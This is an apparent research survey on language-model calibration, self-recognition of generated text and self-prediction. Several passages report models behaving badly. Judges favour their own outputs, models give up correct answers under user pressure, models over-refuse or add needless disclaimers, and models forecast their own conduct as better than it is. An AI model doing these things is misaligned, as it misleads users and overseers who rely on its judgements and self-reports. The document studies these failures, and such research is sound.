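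More training data makes these tokens less likely, but how much less depends on how common rare words are. In many collections of text, the frequency of the word at rank i is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of drawing a token seen only once then changes with the amount of data m as m^(1/α − 1). For α = 1.5 the exponent is −0.33, so ten times more data halves the chance. For α = 1 it is zero and more data doesn't help, because new rare words keep appearing as fast as the model learns the old ones. Cao and colleagues measured α in their three datasets and compared the predicted exponents with the fitted ones:

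| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The prediction gets the main difference right, since results improve with model size much faster on code than on prose. The researchers acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. They suspect that the newer model families do better because their training data changed, but most developers have not published the details needed to check this.

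### Calibrated on its own samples while drifting from human text

A model's predictions on its own samples are calibrated at every step, yet calibration error grows over long generations in these experiments. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token throughout, and a model predicts it almost perfectly but at each step gives a total probability of 0.1% to odd tokens that no person would write there. Suppose also that once an odd token appears, the model's entropy rises to 5 nats and stays there.

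| Position in the text | Chance that an odd token has already appeared | Entropy on own text | Surprise on own text | Log loss on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

On the model's own samples, its entropy and surprise necessarily match at every position. Human text never contains the odd tokens found in these samples, so the model's loss on human text stays at about 3 nats. The model's predictions are right for each context it has produced, but people would not have produced most of the later contexts.

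The same example shows why training doesn't remove the problem. The misplaced 0.1% raises the model's log loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per token, so training does very little to correct it, even though it adds 1.3 nats of entropy by the thousandth token. Braverman and colleagues proved that, in general, low loss on human text does little to constrain what a model generates. For a model with an average divergence from the true distribution of 0.001 nats per token, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, their bound allows a gap of about 15 nats between log loss and entropy. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens has an entropy of only 10.8 nats, so the bound rules out nothing. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates the bound for the total entropy of a text.

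Braverman and colleagues describe a correction that, in principle, also lowers the log loss. It raises the probability of each whole text to a power, as temperature does for single tokens, and then rescales. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, so training can't be expected to find this correction. Cao and colleagues prove that a more tractable method could calibrate entropy without raising log loss, if other models could accurately predict how much entropy would follow each candidate token. The method would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, and they describe it as impractical.

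### Averages and individual predictions

Entropy calibration compares a model's average entropy with its average loss, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if a model's entropy is 1 nat in half of all contexts and 3 nats in the other half, and its true loss is 2 nats in both, the two averages are equal even though entropy differs from loss by 1 nat in every context. Cao and colleagues note that a stricter version would group contexts by the model's entropy and compare entropy with loss within each group, much as ECE groups predictions by confidence, but they did not measure this.

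An untrained model that gives every token the same probability is also entropy calibrated, since its log loss is the same on any text. Improving entropy calibration can make next-token predictions on human text worse. For example, if a base model is well calibrated on human text at temperature 1, lowering the temperature until its entropy matches its log loss makes it overconfident about the next token a person will write.

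## Whether a model recognises its own text and grows more confident on it

Post-trained models predict the next token more confidently on text they wrote than on text by other models, even when nothing in the prompt identifies the author. This recognition is implicit, because it appears in the models' probabilities without anyone asking who wrote the text. When researchers ask directly about authorship, the models' answers are less consistent, and many models' confidence in those answers is badly calibrated.

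### Entropy on own text and on other models' text

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of next-token predictions on several kinds of text. On its own chat replies, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats, so at half of the positions it was almost certain of the next token. On web text with no chat template, the median was 1.74 nats, about the entropy of a choice among six equally likely tokens. But the web text differs from the replies in format and subject as well as author, and it may be harder to predict.

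A more controlled test used five post-trained models with between 27 and 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. Each model answered the same 20 prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?", and was then given all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers were just easier to predict, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on those answers.

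Llama also read the answers in the user's turn and with no chat template. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap between its own answers and the others was largest in the assistant's turn. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn lowered entropy no matter who wrote it, so authorship and role each affect entropy.

The usual assistant style doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers told all five models to act as a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate answers, and the same happened when they were told to act as a scientist.

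The mathematics of sampling does not require a model to be more confident on its own text. Base models, for example, tend to become less certain as they continue their own long texts.

### Model size and training stage

Models with about 2 billion parameters have almost the same entropy on their own answers as on answers from other model families. The gap grows with model size, and at about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own answers.

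The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same entropy on all five sets of answers. However, the "own" answers in that test came from the post-trained Llama, so the test doesn't show how a base model treats text it wrote itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this on OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They had each version read its own text.

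| Version of OLMo-3 | Entropy on own text in the assistant's turn | Entropy on own text in the user's turn or with no template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on others' text | About the same as on others' text |
| After supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example replies | Lower | Higher |
| After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies | Lower | Lower |
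| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, with the largest increase in the gap |

The effect appears before the last stage of training, the only one in which the model trains on replies it has just generated, so a model doesn't need that training to become more confident on its own replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns, or the way developers select the training replies, may matter more, but they don't have a full explanation.

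### How unsurprising text lowers entropy

The proposed mechanism is that a model tracks how surprising recent tokens were and becomes more confident after unsurprising ones. Few tokens in a post-trained model's own text are surprising to it, so its confidence can increase as it reads.

To test this, the researchers took a context in which the model's next-token entropy was H. They appended one token with surprise S and measured the entropy H′ of the following prediction. By trying tokens from the most likely to quite unlikely ones, they found a roughly linear relationship:

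(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise, or how much more surprising it was than the model expected, relative to H. The slope a was similar for Llama's post-trained version in a chat and for both the post-trained and base versions on web text. The intercept β was near zero for both versions on web text and strongly negative in the chat.

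Suppose a is 0.2 and the entropy is 1 nat. On web text, a token with a surprise of 2 nats would raise the entropy to 1.2 nats, and a token with the expected surprise of 1 nat would leave it unchanged. If β were −0.3 in a chat, the first token would lower the entropy to 0.9 nats and the second would lower it to 0.7. The chat test covered only the first token of each reply, so it doesn't show how large β is later in the reply.

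The researchers also found patterns in the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) that track how surprising the latest token was. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and shifting them the other way lowered it. This is good evidence that surprise causes part of the effect. Shifting activations along the patterns that track entropy itself did almost nothing.

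Surprise also depends on what the model was about to write. When asked to "think of a food" and explain why it is interesting, the post-trained Llama chose the same food in far more of its 50 replies than the base model did. Its topic was apparently set before it wrote the first token. The researchers then gave it a prefill, which is text a developer inserts at the start of a model's reply. The prefill, such as "Haggis is", came from Llama's own answer to a prompt about haggis. The rest of the reply had higher entropy when the prefill followed the general prompt than when it followed the haggis prompt, and the same was true in all eight subject areas tested. Llama had written the opening words in both cases, so the difference came from whether they fitted the context.

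### Why lower entropy does not show better calibration

Low entropy means high confidence, but the confidence is justified only if the log loss matches it. On a model's own samples at temperature 1 the match is guaranteed. On text by another author, researchers have to measure both, as these invented figures show:

| Text | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
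| Own samples at temperature 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Justified on average |
| Another model's text, first case | 0.5 | 0.5 | Justified on average |
| Another model's text, second case | 0.5 | 0.8 | Too high |
| Another model's text, third case | 0.5 | 0.4 | Too low |

In all three cases the model is more confident on its own text, but it is better calibrated there only in the last two. Asvin G. and Lindsey report the entropies but do not compare them with log loss on the other models' answers. The excess surprise in their equation is close to the quantity needed for that comparison, but they use it only to study the effect of single tokens. Their results therefore show that post-trained models are more confident on their own text, but not how well calibrated the models are on each other's.

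The smaller Llama model tested by Mudireddy and colleagues gave a text from OpenAI's o1 Pro a much lower probability than the model's entropy implied. This suggests the model was overconfident on another model's text, but the evidence is only one text.

The rise in entropy on other models' text may even improve calibration, and is a problem only if it is larger than the rise in surprise. In the second case above, a model that did not detect the change of author and kept its entropy at 0.3 nats would be more overconfident than one whose entropy rose to 0.5.

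Asvin G. and Lindsey also do not state the temperature at which the models wrote the 20 answers. If it was below 1, the models' unadjusted predictions would be underconfident on their own answers.

### Whether familiarity explains explicit recognition

A model might recognise its own text by how familiar the text is. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well. They disagree about how much of self-recognition familiarity explains.

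In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models two summaries of a news article and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the alternatives came from people and two other models. When shown one summary at a time, GPT-4 denied writing nearly all of them, including its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias. The paired test hides these biases because the model has to claim exactly one of the two summaries.

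The models also tended to rate their own summaries as better. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries strengthened this preference, which the researchers took as evidence that recognition causes it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour their own text because it is familiar, rather than because they recognise it. They asked eight models to choose the better of two chatbot replies and compared the choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. For six of the models, excluding GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the researchers could compute perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and to a similar extent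 whether or not they had written them. This suggests that models can prefer their own text without recognising it, but the researchers could not check this for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias.

Familiarity explains which texts a model prefers much better than it explains which texts the model identifies as its own. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) used summaries and continuations from four datasets. Llama's own texts tended to have lower perplexity than the human ones in all four, and in one dataset they did in 99% of pairs. Yet the correlation between relative perplexity and Llama's judgements of authorship was close to zero when the alternative was human text, and at most 0.16 for any alternative. In most cases Llama would have identified its own text more accurately by relying on perplexity.

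When it saw one text at a time, Llama gave "Yes, I wrote this" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset. The base model stayed near 50%. Length was an important clue. Once the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, Llama could mostly no longer tell its writing from that of other post-trained models, but it could still tell its writing from people's.

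*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) found that perplexity separated models' short news summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the original prompt was included, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 for each of four models. Without the prompt, the AUROC fell to between 0.32 and 0.52, which is roughly chance or worse. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations scored above 0.98 in both cases. The activations therefore contain information about authorship even when perplexity doesn't reflect it, though this doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer questions.

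Memorised text is another problem for the familiarity account, which implies that a model should label any text it can easily predict as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various texts. The model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and nearly zero for well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy on these well-known texts is very low.

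### Explicit reports and the entropy effect

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether a model's explicit reports rely on the same surprise signal that lowers its entropy. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, called a prefill. The model then had to answer a question and say whether its reply contained a prefill.

As a model reads, it stores information about each token and uses it to process later ones. After a prefilled reply about haggis, researchers replaced the stored information about the prompt "Think of a food" with information from a prompt that had asked about haggis, leaving the reply unchanged. Before the change, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in the five subject areas tested. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the reverse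 replacement could make Llama report a prefill that didn't exist.

The researchers then split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions that represent entropy and surprise didn't change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. In this task, the model seems to compare the reply with what it had intended to write, and only when it has to give a verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check a reply against their earlier intentions to judge whether it was intended.

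The separation is less clear for texts outside a conversation. G. asked Llama about summaries it had written under 22 personas. Llama was less likely to say it had written a summary the more its entropy on that summary rose when it read as the default assistant instead of as the original persona (correlation −0.81).

G. also shifted the model's activations along a direction linked to the entropy of upcoming predictions. Shifting towards low entropy made the model label almost every summary as its own, including those by people, and shifting towards high entropy made it label almost none as its own. Most of the effect came from shifting activations on the tokens before the summary. Shifting them only on the summary's own tokens never made the model label a human text as its own. Entropy-related signals can therefore influence explicit answers, though not through a simple check of how predictable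 the summary is. The two results would be compatible if a model can compare a reply with its earlier intentions only in the conversation where it formed them, and needs other clues for an isolated text.

Models can also encode useful information about who wrote a text and still answer badly when asked. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open base models and their post-trained versions on German texts by people and AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not. The answers often leaned the wrong way, giving more weight to "AI" for human texts, and post-training made them worse on average.

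GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the models tested in a pilot for the same work, and they had written the AI messages to sound like students in a group chat. Across five prompts, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The messages were hard to identify because the researchers had cut each one to 25 words and had revised some after students pointed out what still sounded artificial. Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so the ratings often distinguished AI messages even though its yes-or-no answers labelled nearly all of them human. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings scored only 0.20 to 0.34, which means it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the actual AI messages.

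### Confidence in guesses about who wrote a text

A guess about authorship is either right or wrong, so a model's confidence in it can be calibrated like confidence in any other answer. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between confidence and accuracy when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and the models often reported 90% confidence or more when they were wrong. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models could not reliably identify their own writing, and most of their guesses named GPT or Claude.

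In July 2026, Lee tested six models on text written by people (*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*). Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The models had to match the answers to the three ages and genders and state their confidence. The task was designed to mislead. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. Random matching would get a third of the labels right.

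| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | About 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | About 0 |

The accuracies and confidences come from a prompt with no information about the source of the answers. The correlations also use results from three other versions of the prompt.

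The three weakest models performed at or near chance but reported 73% to 88% confidence. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with accuracy 27 percentage points above its confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a user could not have told from its confidence which guesses to trust. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

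These figures are weak evidence of how overconfident the models are in general, because Lee's more than a thousand sessions all used the same three texts. A model that misread the formal answer would repeat the same mistake across sessions. Accuracy also depended on the prompt. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell to 69% when the prompt mentioned a community-college biology final. When it had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without a list of options, it was right only 26% of the time.

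*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much broader collection. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without being given a list of candidates. This is a big improvement on the 2025 results, but it is closer to recognising a family style than one's own text. Opus 5.5 never named the exact model for texts by the 24 models released in 2026, and it attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude.

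The same researchers asked models to name the people who wrote more than 18,000 texts, including peer reviews, stories and Reddit comments. Claude models were again underconfident. On the publicly available texts, Claude Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. Its confidence was still informative, since it was right 87% of the time when it reported 25% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence and performed very poorly. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5.2.

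## Predicting one's own response before giving it

A user might ask a model, "If I told you to name an animal, what would the second letter of your reply be?" The model's forecast and its reply are separate texts with different contexts, so the guarantee for next-token predictions does not cover this kind of self-prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose a user tells a model to name an animal in one word, and at temperature 1 it gives one of three replies, each a single token:

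| Reply | Probability | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | 40% | e |
| tiger | 35% | i |
| lion | 25% | i |

The correct forecast for the second letter is 60% for "i" and 40% for "e". In general, if x is the prompt and y is a possible reply, the correct probability that some property of the reply has the value v is

P(property is v) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all replies y for which the property is v

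The model's forecast is p(v | h), where h is the question about the hypothetical prompt. Suppose it gives a 90% probability that the second letter of its reply would be "e". If a user asks this question 100 times, the model will forecast "e" about 90 times, as the guarantee requires. But if the user gives it the prompt itself 100 times, only about 40 replies will have "e" as their second letter. The forecast is 50 percentage points too high, even though the next-token prediction is calibrated.

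The correct forecast also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature 0, the model always replies "zebra", so the second letter is always "e". At temperature 1, the second letter is more often "i".

To predict its own reply, a model needs to know more than the right answer to the prompt. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), Llama-2-13B-chat gives "5" a probability of over 60% when a prompt asks for a random number between 1 and 10. A truly random draw would produce "5" 10% of the time, but a model that accurately predicts its own response would put the probability above 60%. Similarly, models can correctly repeat that a biased coin has a 70% chance of heads, but their own simulated flips don't match that rate.

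### Early tests

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as hypothetically consistent if it correctly predicts its own response to a prompt. This matters for questions with several steps. For example, to give the running time of the best film of 2022, a model has to work out which film it would name as the best.

The researchers had four GPT-3 models, run at temperature 0, continue 400 openings from Wikipedia articles and 400 from everyday dialogues. They then asked each model which of five continuations it would write. One was its own, three came from the other models and one was the real continuation, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The prompts included up to ten solved examples.

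The three smaller models performed at about chance. The largest, davinci-003, chose its own continuation 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on the dialogues, depending on how many words the options contained. In a separate comparison with the three smaller models, GPT-4 reached 59.9% on the dialogues but 17.9% to 27.4% on Wikipedia.

Chen and colleagues regard these scores as lower bounds, because they counted only answers that gave the letter of the right option, not equivalent answers in words. But the format could also inflate the scores, because the model's own continuation was among the options and the model could choose whichever looked most like its own writing without predicting anything. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the number of words shown, as one would expect if it was partly recognising its own text.

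The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024), a broad test of models' knowledge about themselves, includes a task without this problem. A model sees examples that fit two different rules and has to predict which rule it would follow in a new case. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models did only slightly better than chance.

### Training models to predict themselves

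Binder and colleagues asked whether models could learn to predict their own responses. They first gave a model many prompts at temperature 0 and recorded its replies. The prompts included passages to continue, sequences to extend and choices between two options. From each reply they extracted a simple property, such as its first word, its second character or whether the model chose the option that would make more money.

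They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these properties. Each training example contained the hypothetical prompt, a question about the reply and the correct answer, but not the reply itself. They tested the model on kinds of prompt absent from the training data, so it could not succeed just by memorising how it had responded to particular prompts.

After this training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, even though it is generally more capable. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 also predicted their own behaviour better than a Llama 70B trained on that behaviour did. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to information about themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) and other later work have challenged this conclusion.

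A model might also predict its own behaviour by repeating a fixed description of its habits learned during training. To test this, the researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on different replies to the original prompts, with no new training on hypothetical questions. Its forecasts then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying only on a fixed description would have kept predicting its old behaviour. The new forecasts were still wrong in almost two thirds of cases.

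In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a model with no training in self-prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B to use randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its replies to 500 prompts. When they asked what its first or second word would be, its forecasts shifted towards the words it had learned. The first-word result is weak evidence because the model could produce the right word by answering the prompt inside the question. The second word is a better test because the model would have to skip the first.

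### Calibration of the trained forecasts

Binder and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts were calibrated. They compared the probability a predictor gave to each property with how often Llama's replies had that property at temperature 1.

| Predictor of Llama 70B's behaviour | Mean deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B before training | 23.0 |
| Llama 70B trained to predict itself | 8.7 |
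| GPT-4o trained to predict Llama 70B | 21.3 |

The improvement is surprising because the training answers came only from replies at temperature 0. For the animal prompt above, the training answer would always be "e", from "zebra". Log loss is lowest if the model gives "e" a probability of 100%. Nothing in the training data would show that the model replies "tiger" 35% of the time and "lion" 25% of the time. One would expect such training to make forecasts overconfident about behaviour at temperature 1.

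Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a property of its reply by simulating the reply internally. If so, its uncertainty about the reply would carry over to the prediction. For example, a model that might answer "zebra", "tiger" or "lion" would also be uncertain whether the second letter of its answer will be "e" or "i".

A less interesting explanation is that a predictor has trouble picking the most likely reply when several are almost equally likely. It would then give middling probabilities just when replies vary, without representing how often each one occurs. GPT-4o was trained on the same answers and remained badly calibrated, so training on those answers isn't enough to produce good calibration. But GPT-4o was also worse at predicting which reply Llama would give, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

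### Limits of training

The method worked only for simple properties of short replies. Binder and colleagues could not train a model to predict properties of its own longer replies, such as stories, better than other models could. The training also did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge or to tasks where a model had to coordinate with copies of itself.

Longer replies are harder to predict because each sampled token affects the ones after it. Reasoning also makes replies harder to predict. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem until it has finished working through it. They test this by training a small add-on to a base model to predict, from the question alone, which answer the model will reach.

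In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of how often the models had behaved in certain ways. The models became better at predicting those behaviours, but the training also changed the behaviours, so a model trained this way partly describes how it behaved before the training. Another round of training could update the description and change the behaviour again.

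The gains were also narrow, since training on rates of behaviour did not help models predict their responses to particular questions, or vice versa. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a reply contains information about that reply, which training can teach the model to use in its forecast. No single computation represents how often a model gives way to pressure across hundreds of conversations, so training can only teach that rate as a fact.

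Other kinds of training have transferred better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two models to make choices using random weights for different factors, such as a flat's size and price. They then trained the models on accurate reports of those weights. In new kinds of choice, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose to about 0.75. For preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

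*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change their answer. The models had some skill but made systematic mistakes on simple questions. Reinforcement learning improved overall scores in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. The researchers caution that the improvement may not come from access to the model's own decision process.

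### Words, associations and choices without special training

Most people use models that have not been specially trained to predict their own responses. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), 15 such models listed five words they associated with a target word. In a separate conversation, they had to predict which of several candidate words would be on their lists. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. The researchers compare this with 50% for guessing, but most of the candidate words were not on the lists, so always answering "no" would also have beaten 50%. The models' main mistake was predicting far too many words.

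Newer models can often predict individual words of their own replies. Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict the word at a given position in their reply, up to the tenth, without writing anything first. Accuracy ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 3 Flash at 43%. These scores are well above random guessing, though a model can easily get the first word right by starting its reply.

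In their other test, they gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and let it reason before choosing. They estimated the probabilities p of its final choices from ten attempts at each dilemma. The model then answered without reasoning, either forecasting the choice it would make after reasoning (p′) or choosing immediately (p\*). The forecasts were much closer to p than the immediate choices were, as measured by KL divergence.

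Suppose the model picks the first option 80% of the time after reasoning but 40% of the time when it answers immediately. The divergence from the immediate choice is 0.33 nats, and a forecast of 70% would reduce it to 0.03. A forecast of 50% for every dilemma would reduce it to 0.19, though it contains no information about the model's choices. Asking for a forecast may therefore help partly because it makes the model less confident. Naphade and colleagues suggest that the forecasting prompt leads to a broader reading of the dilemma, which would improve the match even if the model was just thinking about it more carefully.

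### Forecasts of refusals

Refusals are easier to predict than most replies, at least in clear cases. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested models on 300 requests on sensitive topics, from harmless to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Each model predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the request in a new conversation.

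| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Forecasts with confidence 5 | Accuracy of those forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 85% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 65% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 87% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 79% | 76.3% |

The Claude models were well calibrated by this measure, although the ECE depends on how one converts the five ratings into probabilities. Llama predicted too many refusals and was less accurate when it gave the highest confidence than overall.

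All four models did worse on requests they refused in some wordings but not others, with accuracies between 56% and 79%. Part of this drop is unavoidable. If a model refuses one wording in three and cannot tell which, it can be right at most two thirds of the time. A calibrated model would lower its confidence in such cases, but 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with the highest confidence.

The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counts partial refusals, in which a model declines the request but offers something related. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%. Many of the requests are also so clearly safe or harmful that anyone familiar with AI assistants could predict the outcome.

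Ezra and colleagues got much worse results for some models on about 1,000 requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted whether it would answer for only 32% of them. In nearly all the models' errors, they predicted that they would not answer and then did. The researchers relied on each model's own judgement of whether its reply had answered the request, and counted replies in the wrong format as errors, so the 32% figure may understate Gemini's ability.

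### Forecasts of general tendencies

Models are worst at predicting how their behaviour varies between situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. In one evaluation, a user disputes a model's correct answers to questions in various academic subjects. The model has to predict how often it would give up a correct answer in each subject.

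When models predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, which made the predictions nearly useless. The correlation rose to 0.19 when the models were given records of their own behaviour in other situations, and to 0.24 when they were given the exact questions. Asking them how AI agents in general would behave worked about as well as asking about their own behaviour. The larger models did not predict significantly better from descriptions than the smaller ones.

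The predictions were also biased in the models' favour. In the test with disputed answers, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer on any subject. Across the evaluations, rates predicted from descriptions were on average 19 percentage points too low. On PropensityBench, which tests whether models will use harmful tools, they were 42 points too low.

These results are compatible with Gondil's high accuracies. Refusal rates differ greatly and obviously across a list that runs from harmless questions to clearly harmful ones. The difference between how often a model gives way on physics and on law, for example, is smaller and harder to guess from a description.

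Questionnaires about general habits give similar results. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about traits such as refusing too much or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their replies. Models were better at reporting how wordy they were, with a correlation of 0.40. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose descriptions of how they typically carry out everyday tasks, and their choices only partly matched what they did.

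Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests whether models can make good strategic use of information about their own internal states, instead of giving them questionnaires. Models released since early 2024 show growing signs of this ability. A model may therefore be able to use information about itself that it does not report accurately when asked.

Sampling a model's replies is more reliable than asking it to forecast them, if the developer can run the model. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to prompts that contain information a model should ignore, such as the user's own opinion. Models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided without that information. The paper proposes letting the model send the prompt, with that information removed, to a fresh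 copy of itself and read the reply.

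## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model that predicts its own replies well may have information about itself, or it may just know how AI assistants tend to reply, which is often enough to predict a refusal. To find out whether the model has information that others lack, researchers have to compare its predictions with an outsider's predictions of the same replies.

### Privileged access as a testable claim

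Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way in which people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. For language models, the term means information that a model has about itself and that an equally capable, equally informed outsider lacks. If model A has such information, it should win a prediction contest against an outsider B:

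accuracy of A's predictions about A > accuracy of B's predictions about A

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

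A fair comparison between a model and an outsider needs several controls. The outsider must be at least as capable as the model, or it may predict worse simply because it is less skilled. It must also have the same data about the model's behaviour, which Binder and colleagues ensured by training both models on the same records. Finally, researchers need to know how similar the two models are, because an outsider that closely resembles the model may predict it well without any special information.

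The contest should also run in both directions, as these invented accuracies show:

| Predictor | Correct about model A | Correct about model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% |

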